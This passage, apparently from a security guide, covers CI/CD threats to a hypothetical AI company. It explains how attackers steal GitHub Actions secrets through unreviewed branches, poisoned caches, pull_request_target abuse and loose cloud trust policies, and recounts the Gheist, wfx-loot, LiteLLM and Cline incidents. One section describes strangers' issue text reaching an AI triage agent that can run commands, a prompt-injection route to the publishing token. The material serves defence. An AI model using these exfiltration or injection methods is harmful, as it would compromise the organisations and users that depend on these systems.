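Threat 7 in the register is that Fernhill's release workflow can run from unreviewed branches. When the engineer pushes a new branch containing an altered workflow, GitHub can run the altered version before she opens a pull request, even though the team considered code approved only once it was merged.

*Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how attackers used stolen tokens to create a branch in every repository they could reach. Each branch contained a small workflow that printed the repository's secrets into its own log. GitHub's masking missed the secrets because the workflow had re-encoded them. The attackers downloaded the log through GitHub itself and deleted the run seconds later, so there was no outside server for a security team to block. Researchers at the security company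 Wiz recovered more than 13,500 of these branches from over 850 compromised accounts.

The fix is to move the token into a GitHub environment, a named destination such as "production" with its own rules and secrets. Fernhill allows only the main branch to use the environment, so a job on any other branch fails when it tries to use the token. It also requires a named person to approve each release, and turns on the setting that stops people approving their own. GitHub does not offer approvals for private repositories on every plan, but the branch restriction provides most of the protection, because a changed workflow must pass review before it can use the token.

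An environment without these rules adds very little protection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*, one version of the Gheist tool could also collect secrets from environments, which often hold production credentials. Fernhill must also delete the old copy of the token from the repository's general secrets, because workflows on any branch can still read it.

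### Workflows that handle strangers' contributions

Suppose Fernhill lets shop owners correct its help pages. A shop owner copies the public documentation repository, edits a page and opens a pull request. GitHub normally runs the tests for such a request with a read-only token and no secrets, because a stranger wrote the code.

Fernhill also wants a workflow to post a preview of the page as a comment, which requires more permission than GitHub gives to a stranger's tests. GitHub's `pull_request_target` trigger allows this by running the repository's own version of the workflow, which the stranger cannot edit, with the repository's secrets. This protection fails if the workflow then fetches the proposed files and runs any of them, such as a build script the stranger has changed. Pasting the pull request's title into a command is also unsafe, because part of the title may then run as a command.

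Google Cloud reports that a criminal group it tracks as UNC6780 abused this trigger to obtain secrets and write permissions. The group typically put credential-stealing code into packages. In some incidents Google investigated, the group also tried to move from compromised AI software into the victim's wider network.

Fernhill splits the job between two workflows. One builds the stranger's page and has no access to secrets. The other has permission to comment and treats the finished page as untrusted data that it never runs. GitHub can also hold an outside contributor's workflows until a maintainer approves them, but that setting does not apply to workflows triggered by `pull_request_target`.

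### Caches shared with release jobs

Workflows often save downloaded packages in a cache so that the next run starts faster. GitHub lets a job restore caches from its own branch or from the main branch, so a cache saved on an engineer's experimental branch cannot reach a release that runs on main. However, some low-trust jobs run in the context of the main branch, including jobs that handle strangers' pull requests through `pull_request_target`. If one of them runs a stranger's code, that code can leave altered files in the main branch's cache, even if the job has no secrets. The release job later restores those files and runs them with access to the publishing token.

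In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used package of computer-vision models. According to Larson's analysis for the package registry PyPI, *Supply-chain attack analysis: Ultralytics*, they altered the package through a poisoned cache during the build, so the published version contained code that was not in the repository. They then released further harmful versions using an old publishing token that the project had not revoked. Reviewing the source code would not have revealed the harmful code in either case.

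Release jobs should therefore not restore any caches. Each release will take a few minutes longer, which matters little for a company that publishes once or twice a week.

### Runners that outlive the job

GitHub's own runners are fresh virtual machines that it discards after each job. Many companies also operate their own runners, to reach internal systems or because they need particular hardware. If a company reuses one of these machines for several jobs, a job can leave behind an altered tool that later jobs may run, or read credentials that an earlier job left on the disk.

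AI companies are especially likely to have this problem. Machines with GPUs are expensive, so researchers share them, and nobody wants to rebuild them after every job. The machines also need fast access to the training data and the weight store. At Fernhill, a workflow for a minor test could run on the machine that had saved the previous night's checkpoint.

Attackers have recently looked for such machines. According to iXBT's *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026), the script in the November attacks could collect extra cloud credentials on a company's own runners by querying the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a virtual machine information about itself. On 19 October, the Gheist attackers added a job that searched such runners for keys, although Wiz described the job as buggy.

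Fernhill sets its runners to rebuild after every job, keeps separate runners for releases, and limits which repositories can send jobs to each group of runners. It also removes the runners' standing cloud permissions, so each job must request its own.

### Secrets and tokens that reach many repositories

An organisation on GitHub can store a secret once and share it with all its repositories, only the private ones, or only those it selects. Sharing with all of them saves time, but if Fernhill shares a cloud key this way, the key is also available to the ten contractors who write help pages. Fernhill can prevent this by selecting only the repositories that need the key.

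Personal access tokens, which let a program act for a user, cause a similar problem. GitHub's older type can access every repository its owner can, including an employer's. A newer type covers only chosen repositories and permissions. An organisation can block the older type, as Fernhill does.

An older token needs a separate permission to change workflow files, but without that permission it can still change the scripts that those workflows run.

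Connected applications also hold tokens. StepSecurity found that the November attackers opened 173 pull requests with tokens issued to the app of Fly.io, a hosting company. GitHub had issued the tokens when users connected their accounts to the app, which could write to code, workflows and pull requests. StepSecurity had no evidence that anyone had broken into Fly.io, and most of the attackers' activity used other credentials. The identity manager at Fernhill adds connected apps to her list of accounts with write access.

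Thieves get tokens and accounts in several ways. GitHub's *Hardening repositories against credential theft* points to malware on users' own computers. Wiz traced the Gheist tokens to this kind of malware and to earlier supply-chain compromises, including the March 2026 compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. Okta, which sells login software, describes an attack in which criminals phished four PyPI users, created two tokens and published harmful versions of the num2words package. PyPI said a phishing-resistant login method would have prevented the attack. Such a method does not help once a thief has copied an existing token, because the token works without a login.

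### Cloud roles that trust a whole repository

Companies can avoid storing permanent cloud keys in GitHub secrets, where a thief could find them. When a job needs the cloud, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that lasts a few minutes and identifies the job's repository and branch. The cloud provider checks these details against a trust policy, a rule the company wrote for a particular role, and opens a session if they match.

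The weakness is usually in the trust policy. If Fernhill's policy accepts any job from the training repository, a workflow on a new branch can open the same session as a reviewed release. In the Gheist campaign, Wiz saw in companies' cloud logs that their existing workflows had run on the attackers' branches and taken on roles in AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Hours later, somebody used cloud credentials from the same organisations to list the contents of AWS's secrets store, although Wiz does not say how they obtained those credentials.

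A policy should name one protected branch or one environment. When a job uses an environment, its identity token by default names the environment and not the branch, so a policy that trusts "production" accepts jobs from any branch allowed to use "production". Fernhill has to check both the policy and the environment's branch rule.

Strict policies fail if harmful code gets into the trusted job itself. Kurmi (2026) reports that in May attackers used hijacked identity tokens to publish harmful versions of several TanStack packages, which developers download millions of times a week, through the project's own release workflow. The packages had valid provenance, the signed record of how and where a package was built that SLSA specifies, because the project's real workflow had built them.

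### Changing the model without touching code

All of these routes end with somebody using a credential they should not have. At an AI company, someone with write access to a repository can do harm without such a credential. Fernhill's training run reads a configuration file and a data manifest from the training repository, then uses its own permissions, which Fernhill granted deliberately, to read the data and save the weights. Someone who edits either file can change the model without opening the weight store, and Fernhill's diagram shows no boundary between the repository and the weight store.

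Reverting a bad line of code removes it from the next release, but reverting a change to a training configuration may not undo the harm. Any model trained with the altered configuration keeps what it learned, and so does any model later trained from its checkpoints. Changes to prompts are easier to reverse, but they take effect sooner. If the evaluation thresholds are in the same repository, one pull request can add bad data and lower the score the model needs to pass.

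The boundary is better placed where weights move from research into the product. If Fernhill required a review before every training run, approvers would soon stop reading so many requests, as with the weight store. The release workflow accepts weights only if their record names a reviewed commit on the main branch and the fingerprints of the data match the manifest in that commit. The training workflow writes the record, and researchers cannot edit it.

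GitHub can also require specific people, listed in a code owners file, to approve changes to specific files. Fernhill assigns prompts to the product owner, manifests to the person responsible for the data, and thresholds to someone who does not train models. The code owners file needs an owner too, or anyone with a cooperative reviewer can remove the other owners from it.

There is less evidence for this route than for the others. In the Grok cases, people at xAI changed a live prompt without review, but reports on the credential thefts of 2025 and 2026 do not describe an altered model. Thieves who want money have easier options, so Fernhill should worry more about a rival, a disgruntled researcher or an honest mistake.

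### What branch protection and review cover

Teams tend to expect too much of a rule that requires review on the main branch.

| Action | Does the rule stop it? |
|---|---|
| Pushing a change straight to main | Yes, unless the account is exempt |
| Running an altered workflow from another branch | No |
| Reading a secret that any branch may use | No |
| Adding commits after a colleague has approved | Only if new commits cancel earlier approvals |
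| Publishing by pushing a version tag (a label on a commit that can trigger a release) | No, tags need their own rule |
| Loosening a cloud role's trust policy in the cloud account | No |

Accounts exempt from branch protection are common. By default, GitHub does not apply the rules to a repository's administrators, and teams often exempt the bots that update version numbers. Bailey (2026) reports in *wfx-loot* that the November attackers had stolen bot accounts that could bypass branch protection, so ordinary review did not stop them.

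The attackers also forged passing results for the automated checks that a branch may require, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos*. This is possible because any account with write access can report a result under any check's name. Fernhill therefore changes its rules to accept a check only from a named app. It also removes administrators' exemption from the rules and lets its version bot write to a separate branch.

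Code review is still worth having, although reviewers can only judge the changes that reach them. It forces an attacker with one stolen account to involve a second person, and it leaves a record of who approved each change. GitHub advises repository owners to check added workflow files especially carefully, including in private repositories.

### The wfx-loot campaign

At about 12:45 UTC on 10 November 2026, someone began using stolen GitHub credentials to open pull requests titled "docs: dependency audit notes". The security company Aikido, which named the campaign wfx-loot, counted 4,837 compromised accounts and pull requests in 61,764 repositories, or about 13 repositories per account. Help Net Security reports that 10,431 of the requests went to repositories that the accounts did not own but could reach as collaborators or organisation members.

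The pull requests did nothing harmful themselves, but they showed the attacker which repositories a stolen token could write to. In some of those, the attacker then added a script of about 1,500 lines, usually to an existing workflow but sometimes to a package's installation step or a new workflow on a temporary branch. A script in the installation step could also run on the computer of any developer who installed the package.

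The script collected secrets from GitHub, credentials for cloud services, keys for AI services such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the repository's own source code. Within about a minute, the attacker usually reversed the change to the main branch and deleted the record of the run. The only trace was often a missing number in the list of workflow runs. Ninety-two per cent of the pull requests were still open when Aikido reported on them, which suggests that most owners had not noticed.

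The script used the secrets it stole to enter companies' cloud accounts and leave other ways back in, so replacing every token in GitHub would not have shut the intruder out. It created long-lived AWS keys and rewrote a role's trust policy so that any AWS account could use the role. In Azure, it added credentials that let workflows in the compromised repository sign in without a password. A company has to find and remove each of these changes. It makes sense to do so before issuing new secrets, because an intruder who is still in the cloud account may be able to read them.

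Victims could not rely on blocking the attacker's servers either. StepSecurity found that from about 05:30 UTC on 12 November, new copies of the script sent stolen data only to a Telegram chat.

The published figures differ because researchers were counting an attack in progress.

- **Pull requests.** StepSecurity found more than 63,000 on the morning of 12 November. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* later gave 66,500.
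- **Thefts.** iXBT cites Aikido's count of 1,806 repositories where the script ran, while TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* gives at least 1,835. Cybernews reports about 1,970 confirmed cases, which may count runs rather than repositories.
- **Repositories altered.** The security company SafeDep found harmful changes in 8,093 repositories, including those where the script may never have run. It looked only at the main branches of public projects.

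The figure of 1,835 is therefore a minimum for public repositories around 12 November. The script had settings for private repositories, so it may also have run where outside researchers could not see it.

TechRadar notes that Aikido had not said how the attacker got the accounts. One clue is an overlap with GhostAction, an October campaign. Accounts caught up in GhostAction were about 1,000 times more likely to appear in wfx-loot, and in more than 100 repositories the new script was inside GhostAction's own workflow files. Aikido still thinks different people were responsible, because the tools and servers differed. Plausibly, the owners never cleaned up after the first theft and a second group obtained the same credentials.

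### How common the weaknesses are

Victim counts reflect how many credentials attackers held more than how many workflows are badly configured, but they do show that such attacks recur. Wiz's *GhostAction campaign* describes a campaign reported in September 2025 in which attackers took 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories. ThaiCERT's *Megalodon Supply Chain Attack Impacts More Than 5,500 GitHub Repositories* (2026) reports that attackers pushed more than 5,700 harmful changes in six hours on 18 May 2026.

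Stolen secrets do not always lead to further harm. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) reports that attackers took publishing tokens from some projects but apparently never used them on PyPI, which then invalidated the tokens.

*Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. It found that 99.8% of the workflows had permission to write to the repository when they should have had read-only access, largely because GitHub granted write access by default. In February 2023 GitHub made read-only access the default for new organisations and repositories, but existing organisations kept their old settings, so the share today is probably lower but still substantial.

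*ARGUS* (Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues, 2023) looked for a narrower flaw, in which text from an outsider can end up inside a command. It analysed about 2.8 million workflows and found serious cases in 4,307, or roughly 0.16%. Flaws that a complete stranger could exploit in this way were therefore much rarer than excessive permissions, which were nearly universal. Excessive permissions do harm only once an intruder gets in, when they determine how much the intruder can do. Neither study covers the private repositories that most companies use for their products, or the trust policies in their cloud accounts.

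### What GitHub has changed

In December 2025 GitHub changed `pull_request_target` to always use the workflow from the repository's default branch, normally main. Until then, a stranger could direct a pull request at an old branch that still contained a flawed workflow, even if the maintainers had fixed it on main. The change closed that gap, but a flawed workflow on the default branch is as exposed as before.

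Since 28 July 2026 GitHub has also held workflow runs that look malicious in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. All the Gheist runs that Wiz examined in public repositories were still waiting for approval, so the attackers got nothing from them. The hold does not apply in private repositories or on the version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers, and Wiz saw the attackers' workflows finish there.

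The hold also did not prevent thefts from more than 1,800 public repositories in November. Gheist added new workflows on new branches, whereas wfx-loot mostly edited workflows that projects already used, often on the main branch. The wfx-loot runs probably looked more like normal work, although GitHub may have had other reasons for allowing them.

Fernhill's training repository is private, so the hold would not protect it. The build engineer restricts its cloud role to the main branch and copies GitHub's audit log to the separate store that platform engineers cannot edit. Once a week he checks the numbered list of workflow runs for gaps.

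## Worked example: who can reach the model weights

RAND urges AI companies to reduce the number of people authorised to access their model weights. Fernhill seems to have done so. Of its 60 staff, only the six platform engineers have permission to copy the weights out of their store. Researchers can open the weights but need a colleague's approval to copy them.

An access list like this shows only direct grants. Effective access is everything a principal can reach by following chains of permissions, so finding it requires a map of those chains. Fernhill's team maps the permissions as they stood before the build engineer changed anything, so the team can measure what each repair achieves.

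### Permissions as a graph

A permission graph is a set of points joined by arrows. The points are principals, repositories, workflows, cloud roles and assets, and an arrow from one point to another means the first "can act as" or "can change" the second. If a chain of arrows leads from an engineer to the weights, anyone who takes over her account can follow the same chain.

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) applied the idea to an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. Its graph had an arrow from each machine to every account that had logged in there, because an intruder on the machine could act as those users. Other arrows ran from accounts to the groups they belonged to, and from accounts and groups to the machines they administered. The graph had about 352,000 points and 4.5 million arrows. Of 1,000 machines picked at random, 981 would let an intruder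 go on to compromise more than 1,000 others.

A program then proposed arrows to remove, favouring those that lay on many paths, and the researchers accepted the ones they thought staff could do without. After ten rounds, only 41 of 1,000 machines led to more than 1,000 others. Simple rules did much worse. Taking administrator rights away from the most powerful groups left more than 500 such machines, and also limiting powerful accounts to a single machine still left more than 240. These figures come from tracing the graph, not from real break-ins, but they suggest that cutting the largest individual permissions works much less well than examining the chains of access.

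*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that each arrow in older attack graphs had explicit conditions an attacker must meet, whereas a graph built from permissions alone is a static abstraction unless somebody ties each arrow to a step that would work. Fernhill therefore writes that step beside each arrow on its map.

| From | To | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Platform engineer | Weights | Direct permission to copy them |
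| Product engineer | Application repository | Write access |
| Application repository | Weight-reading role | A workflow on any branch can take the role |
| Weight-reading role | Weights | The role's own permission |
| Researcher | Training repository | Write access |
| Training repository | Training machine | Training jobs run there |
| Training machine | Weights | Credentials for the weight store stay on its disk |
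| Contractor | Documentation repository | Write access |
| Documentation repository | Bot token | A workflow on any branch can read the token |
| Bot token | The other three repositories | Write access, exempt from review |
| Infrastructure repository | Weights | Its code decides who may copy them |

### The search

A short program can find everything reachable from a starting point:

```
reached  = {start}
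to_check = [start]
while to_check is not empty:
    here = remove one point from to_check
    for each arrow from here to next:
        if next is not in reached:
            add next to reached
            add next to to_check
return reached
```

The `reached` list keeps the program from looping forever when two points can change each other. Starting from a contractor, the program finds the documentation repository, the bot token and the other three repositories. From those it finds the weight-reading role, the training machine and the weights.

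To learn who can reach the weights, the team starts at the weights and follows the arrows backwards, which takes one search instead of one for each of Fernhill's 60 people. The search reaches the platform engineers after one arrow, the product engineers and researchers after three, and the contractors after four. All 60 people, including those who write the help pages, can take a copy of the weights without anyone's approval.

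Intruders have followed chains like these. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) summarises a case reported by Google in which attackers who controlled a GitHub account extracted a service account's token from a GitHub secret. They used the token to take over an AWS role that trusted GitHub, and so reached the victim's production systems.

### What each repair achieves

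The search finds three routes besides the direct grant. Route A runs through the application repository and adds the 30 product engineers to those who can reach the weights. Route B runs through the training machine and adds the 14 researchers. Route C runs through the bot token and adds the 10 contractors. SpecterOps' *Taming the Attack Graph* (2025) describes a case similar to route C, in which a client's secret scanner gave access to credentials for several systems.

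If each account independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one of *n* accounts is compromised that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Routes still open | People who can copy the weights | Chance that at least one account falls |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60 | 45% |
| B and C | 30 | 26% |
| C | 16 | 15% |
| None | 6 | 5.9% |

Fernhill closes route A by changing the role's trust policy so that only the job that installs new weights on the assistant's servers can assume the role, and only from the main branch. It closes route B by rebuilding the training machine after every job and giving each job a credential that can save that job's checkpoints but cannot read the released weights. For route C, it replaces the bot token with one that can write only to the documentation repository.

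The bot token gives the contractors three ways to the weights, so they stay in the count until the last repair. After Fernhill closes route A, a tester who tries the contractors' path through the application repository will find it blocked and may wrongly conclude that contractors no longer have access.

The 5.9% also leaves out pairs of accounts. Product engineers can still edit the job that installs the weights if a colleague approves the change. If any of the 30 may approve another's change, an intruder with two of their accounts can copy the weights. The chance that at least two of the 30 fall is

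1 − 0.99³⁰ − 30 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁹ ≈ 3.6%

Together with the six platform engineers, that makes about 9.3%. The search misses this path because it follows one starting point at a time, while getting a change through review takes two engineers, like an AND node in an attack tree. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) models permissions as a hypergraph, whose links can join more than two points, so one link could represent two engineers acting together. Fernhill could more simply require a platform engineer's approval for changes to that job. An intruder would then need a platform engineer's account, which the 5.9% already covers.

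The count also depends on the target. RAND notes that companies can keep weights on central, secured servers, while research ideas spread through code, documents and conversations. That suggests the weights occupy a single point on the map, but Fernhill's researchers also keep checkpoints on their laptops. If the target is checkpoints, 20 people still have access after all three repairs, and the chance that at least one of their accounts is compromised is 18%.

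### From an issue to the publishing token

The team next searches backwards from the publishing token, expecting to find engineers. It also finds everyone with a GitHub account.

The triage agent reads issues filed by the public. It can run commands on its runner to search the code, and its workflow runs on the main branch. It can therefore poison the cache that the release workflow restores while that workflow holds the token. The agent's own credentials cannot change any code, so nothing looks wrong on the access list. The map shows this route only if the cache has its own point.

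A model will often ignore instructions in a stranger's text, but the team cannot guarantee that it will, so they keep the arrow from the public to the agent.

This happened at Cline, which makes a coding agent. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that in December 2025 the company set up an AI model to sort issues and let it run commands. The workflow could only read the repository, but it shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which could read the publishing credentials. A security researcher reported the flaw on 1 January, and the company acted only when he published it on 9 February. Cline failed to revoke a publishing token, and on 17 February someone used it to release a version that installed an unrelated, harmless program on users' computers. That version stayed available for about eight hours.

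GitHub has since closed part of this route. According to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), since 26 June a job on the main branch can read the cache but not write to it if a non-collaborator can trigger the job. The change covers `pull_request_target` and workflows that start when a stranger comments on an issue. Scheduled jobs can still write to the cache. Fernhill's triage workflow collects new issues on an hourly schedule, so GitHub treats it as trusted even though strangers wrote all the text it reads.

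The three repairs change the cloud role, the training machine and the bot token, and none of them closes this route because it uses none of these. Approval by a named person does not help either, because the approver sees the reviewed source code but not the cached files. Fernhill has to stop the release workflow from restoring caches, and it also removes the agent's ability to run commands. The strangers could not have continued to the weights, because neither workflow had permission to request the identity token that the cloud role requires. While route A was open, adding that permission to either workflow would have been enough for them to reach the weights.

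### Accounts that fall together

The 1% is invented, and the assumption of independence is probably wrong, because one cause often reaches many accounts at once, as in the wfx-loot campaign. Suppose the 30 product engineers work in six teams of five, and each team installs the same tools, so a harmful tool compromises all five accounts or none. If each account still has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of the 30 is compromised drops from 26% to 5.9%, because there are only six independent chances of compromise instead of 30. The chance that two or more are compromised rises from 3.6% to 5.9%, because any compromise now affects five accounts. Under these conditions, Fernhill's table is too pessimistic, but its review rule gives less protection than it appears to.

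Compromise can also spread from one account to another, which Dunagan and colleagues set out to measure. If breaking into one product engineer's laptop always gave the intruder a colleague's login too, the 3.6% would become 26%.

The percentages describe compromised accounts, not stolen weights, because an intruder still has to find the route to the weights. Dunagan and colleagues argue, though, that administrators cannot rely on attack paths being hard to discover. The counts of people don't depend on any of these assumptions, so the head of security reports the counts to the chief executive and uses the percentages only to compare repairs.

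### Permissions that have changed since the last scan

The map can be wrong because its data is out of date. Staff at the organisation in the *Heat-ray* study sometimes kept administrator rights on servers they no longer ran, and periodic scans of each machine's administrators could miss recent changes.

Temporary access is harder to capture. If a Fernhill engineer holds a powerful role for two hours on Thursday, a map drawn on Monday will not show it. *SkyEye* (2025), which covers permissions in AWS, warns that snapshots can misrepresent such access, for example when a role gains extra rights during a deployment. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, studied the accounts that programs use in a large organisation's Azure cloud. Some accounts moved repeatedly through the same sets of permissions, which revealed lasting patterns of escalation that a snapshot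 would miss.

An arrow can also disappear from the data while the access remains. When Cline replaced its credentials, staff deleted the wrong token and then checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked. Rizwan writes that Cline now tests the credential directly. Fernhill redraws its map every night and keeps the old versions so it can look for roles that come and go. It removes an arrow only after someone has tried the old credential and found that it no longer works.

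### Tools that draw the graph

Fernhill can draw this graph by hand because it has only four repositories. Larger companies need software. The best-known example is BloodHound, made by the security company SpecterOps, which first mapped the directories companies use to manage Windows accounts. Its GitHub extension maps users, teams, branches, protection rules, workflows, secrets and links to cloud providers. SpecterOps offers the extension for both the paid and community editions, and says its research on GitHub attack paths is ongoing. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) describes support for more than 20 types of AWS resource and over 150 kinds of relationship.

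Joining the systems in one graph is useful because a chain may cross several of them. SpecterOps (2026) says that at one client, any employee with an Okta account could take over critical GitHub repositories and from there assume powerful AWS roles. This is a vendor's account of an unnamed customer, but Fernhill's routes A and C also start in GitHub and end in the cloud.

AWS's own tool, IAM Access Analyzer, has been able since 2025 to list which users and roles inside an organisation can reach chosen resources, and AWS says it checks those resources daily. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, it combines all the policies that apply, but it cannot produce these findings for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. For Fernhill, it would list the role that can read the weights but not the 30 product engineers who can make a workflow assume that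 role.

Principal Mapper, from the security company NCC Group, draws AWS users and roles as points in a graph. When asked what one of them can do, it also checks every other user or role that the first can act as, as *Principal Mapper (PMapper)* explains. Cartography, an open-source tool, covers many kinds of permission but draws arrows only for those on a list that its user can edit. Cartography's *Permissions Mapping* says that working out and storing all permissions is infeasible. A missing arrow may therefore mean only that the permission was not on the list.

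SpecterOps does not list caches in its summary of what the GitHub extension models, and a permissions scan will not show that a stranger's text reaches an agent. Fernhill would add arrows for both by hand, along with one for the credentials on the training machine's disk.

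## Suppliers: packages, build tools, model files and developer tools

The arrows on Fernhill's map start from people, workflows and credentials, but outsiders wrote much of the software that runs at each point. An attacker who alters a package doesn't need to touch an account at Fernhill. Fernhill's own update process delivers the altered package, and the attacker gets the permissions of every build that installs it.

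### Five questions for each supplier

Fernhill's team asks five questions about everything it takes from others: what code runs, where, which credentials that code could read there, how updates arrive, and how soon anyone would notice a bad update. The build engineer starts the inventory from the logs of recent workflow runs, because a tool that a workflow downloads while running may not appear in any dependency list. He then adds the extensions on engineers' laptops and the files researchers have downloaded.

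| What runs | Where | Credentials within reach | How updates arrive | Who would notice a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanner | Release workflow | The publishing token | Newest version at every run | Nobody at Fernhill |
| Packages in the application | Builds, then the live servers | The payment credential | An engineer edits the dependency list | A reviewer sees the new version number but not the code |
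| Downloaded model | Training machine | The training job's storage credential | A researcher fetches a new version | Researchers, if their evaluations happen to cover the change |
| Editor extensions | Engineers' laptops | Everything the engineer can reach | Automatically | Perhaps the laptop's security software |
| Delivery company's tool server | The supplier's computers | Fernhill's key for the service, customers' addresses | The supplier changes it at will | Customers who complain |

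The scanner is the worst entry, although Fernhill installed it to improve security. It can read the token that publishes to the shops, and it changes without anyone at Fernhill approving the change. The team had overlooked it because it is not part of the product. The build engineer moves the scan to a separate job with no secrets and pins the scanner to one version. A bad version could still read the source code but could not publish anything.

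Answers to the last question tend to be too optimistic, so Fernhill tests them. A platform engineer adds a harmless extra file to a private copy of a package, lets the build install that copy and waits to see who reports the file. If nobody reports it within a month, the entry becomes "nobody".

### Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets an application call AI models from many companies through one interface, so it often has access to the API keys for all of them. Its developers used Trivy, the security scanner, to check their code.

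Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace the attack on Trivy to attackers who abused a `pull_request_target` workflow, a type used to handle strangers' contributions. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, said in its advisory that it had replaced its credentials after an earlier break-in, but not all at once, so the attackers may have captured the new ones. On 19 March the attackers used Trivy's release bot to publish a malicious version, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. They call themselves TeamPCP, and SOCRadar identifies them as UNC6780, a criminal group that Google Cloud has linked to other thefts from workflows.

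LiteLLM's chief executive and head of technology gave three reasons why a bad scanner could do so much damage (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). Every step of their build shared one environment on CircleCI, a service that runs builds. The credentials for publishing were permanent secrets in that environment. The scanning job downloaded the scanner, Trivy, without pinning it to a specific version. Boost Security found that the job had access to more than 230 secrets, including the password for publishing to PyPI.

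On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, someone bypassed LiteLLM's build system and uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. Both versions stole passwords and keys, and 1.82.8 did so whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, but asks anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check their systems. SOCRadar reports that an analysis in August found the exposure had begun before that 40-minute period.

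A user noticed the LiteLLM attack by accident when the malware started so many copies of itself that his computer ran out of memory, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. He also found that the new versions of LiteLLM had no matching release on GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*.

By then the attacker also controlled the chief executive's GitHub account. Boost Security found that a researcher reported the malware on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC, and the attacker closed the report 61 minutes later. Other accounts buried it in 334 comments, 293 of them generic thanks. The attacker then made 70 private repositories public in just over three minutes, and some of them held customers' production settings. Anyone who relied on that page for warnings would have seen a closed report, so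 Fernhill's team also subscribes to alerts from an independent source.

### What the March reports agree on

The sources agree about the direct upload, the two bad versions and the theft of publishing credentials, but they differ on which build system was involved. A malware record from Google's open-source security team, reproduced in Vulners' *MAL-2026-2144 Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026), attributes the incident to a security scan in a GitHub workflow. The maintainers say everything ran on CircleCI, and they are the better source because they operated the system. Boost Security also read logs of the scanning job on CircleCI. In its *Reminder*, CircleCI told customers that its notice about the incident was unrelated to its own product, which is consistent with a harmful tool running inside a customer's job.

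The link between the LiteLLM compromise and Trivy is less certain than most summaries suggest. According to an advisory in the Python community's database, reprinted by Openwall (2026), an exploited Trivy dependency exposed a publishing token, but LiteLLM only says it "believes" the compromise started there. In every CircleCI run that Boost Security sampled from between 19 and 24 March, the job had installed the clean version of Trivy. The bad version may have reached another job or a developer's computer by a different route. Trivy is still the most likely source, given the timing and because the same group carried out both attacks, but nobody has published evidence identifying the exact machine.

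Sources also differ on how many version tags the attacker altered on Trivy's ready-made GitHub action, with Boost Security giving 75 of 76 and Aqua Security's advisory 76 of 77. Either way, the attacker changed all but one, so a project that referred to the action by version number would almost certainly have run the attacker's code. The difference does not matter for LiteLLM, because Boost Security found no use of the action in LiteLLM's workflows.

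It is unclear how many organisations lost credentials in the LiteLLM supply chain attack. The security company CloudSEK estimated that 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines were exposed, but calls this reconstructed exposure and not proof of a breach, according to Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations*. Hudson Rock, another security company, linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. That is firmer evidence of theft, though a link to a domain does not show that the thieves got into the company's systems.

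### The second LiteLLM compromise, October 2026

LiteLLM paused releases after March and rebuilt its release process. It separated testing, scanning and publishing, replaced permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones, and began signing its container images (packaged, ready-to-run copies of the software). Yet on 21 October, in LiteLLM's words, its "own release pipeline built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

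A leaked master key to an internal platform for AI agents let attackers poison LiteLLM. In May somebody had exposed the key by committing a file that contained it to a public repository. The team removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. LiteLLM first suspected a recently patched vulnerability and tokens left in logs, and several news reports repeat that explanation, but Jensen and Wang (2026) corrected it two days later in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

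On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform, which held a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the whole organisation. The attacker used that token to obtain two engineers' tokens. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to one laptop in the office. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week so that two engineers could deliver fixes to customers every day. The attacker started the release from one account, approved it from another, and used a third to delete the records.

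This is a real example of a path that Fernhill's search missed in the previous exercise, where an intruder holds two engineers' accounts. One owner's token led to the other two accounts, so they were not compromised independently.

Security companies spotted the compromised version of LiteLLM within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, but it stayed on PyPI for 104 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads, which may include many automated ones. The attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the theft. Fast detection by a specialist therefore helps customers only if something stops their systems from installing the package while it is still available.

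### The Claude Code extension, October 2026

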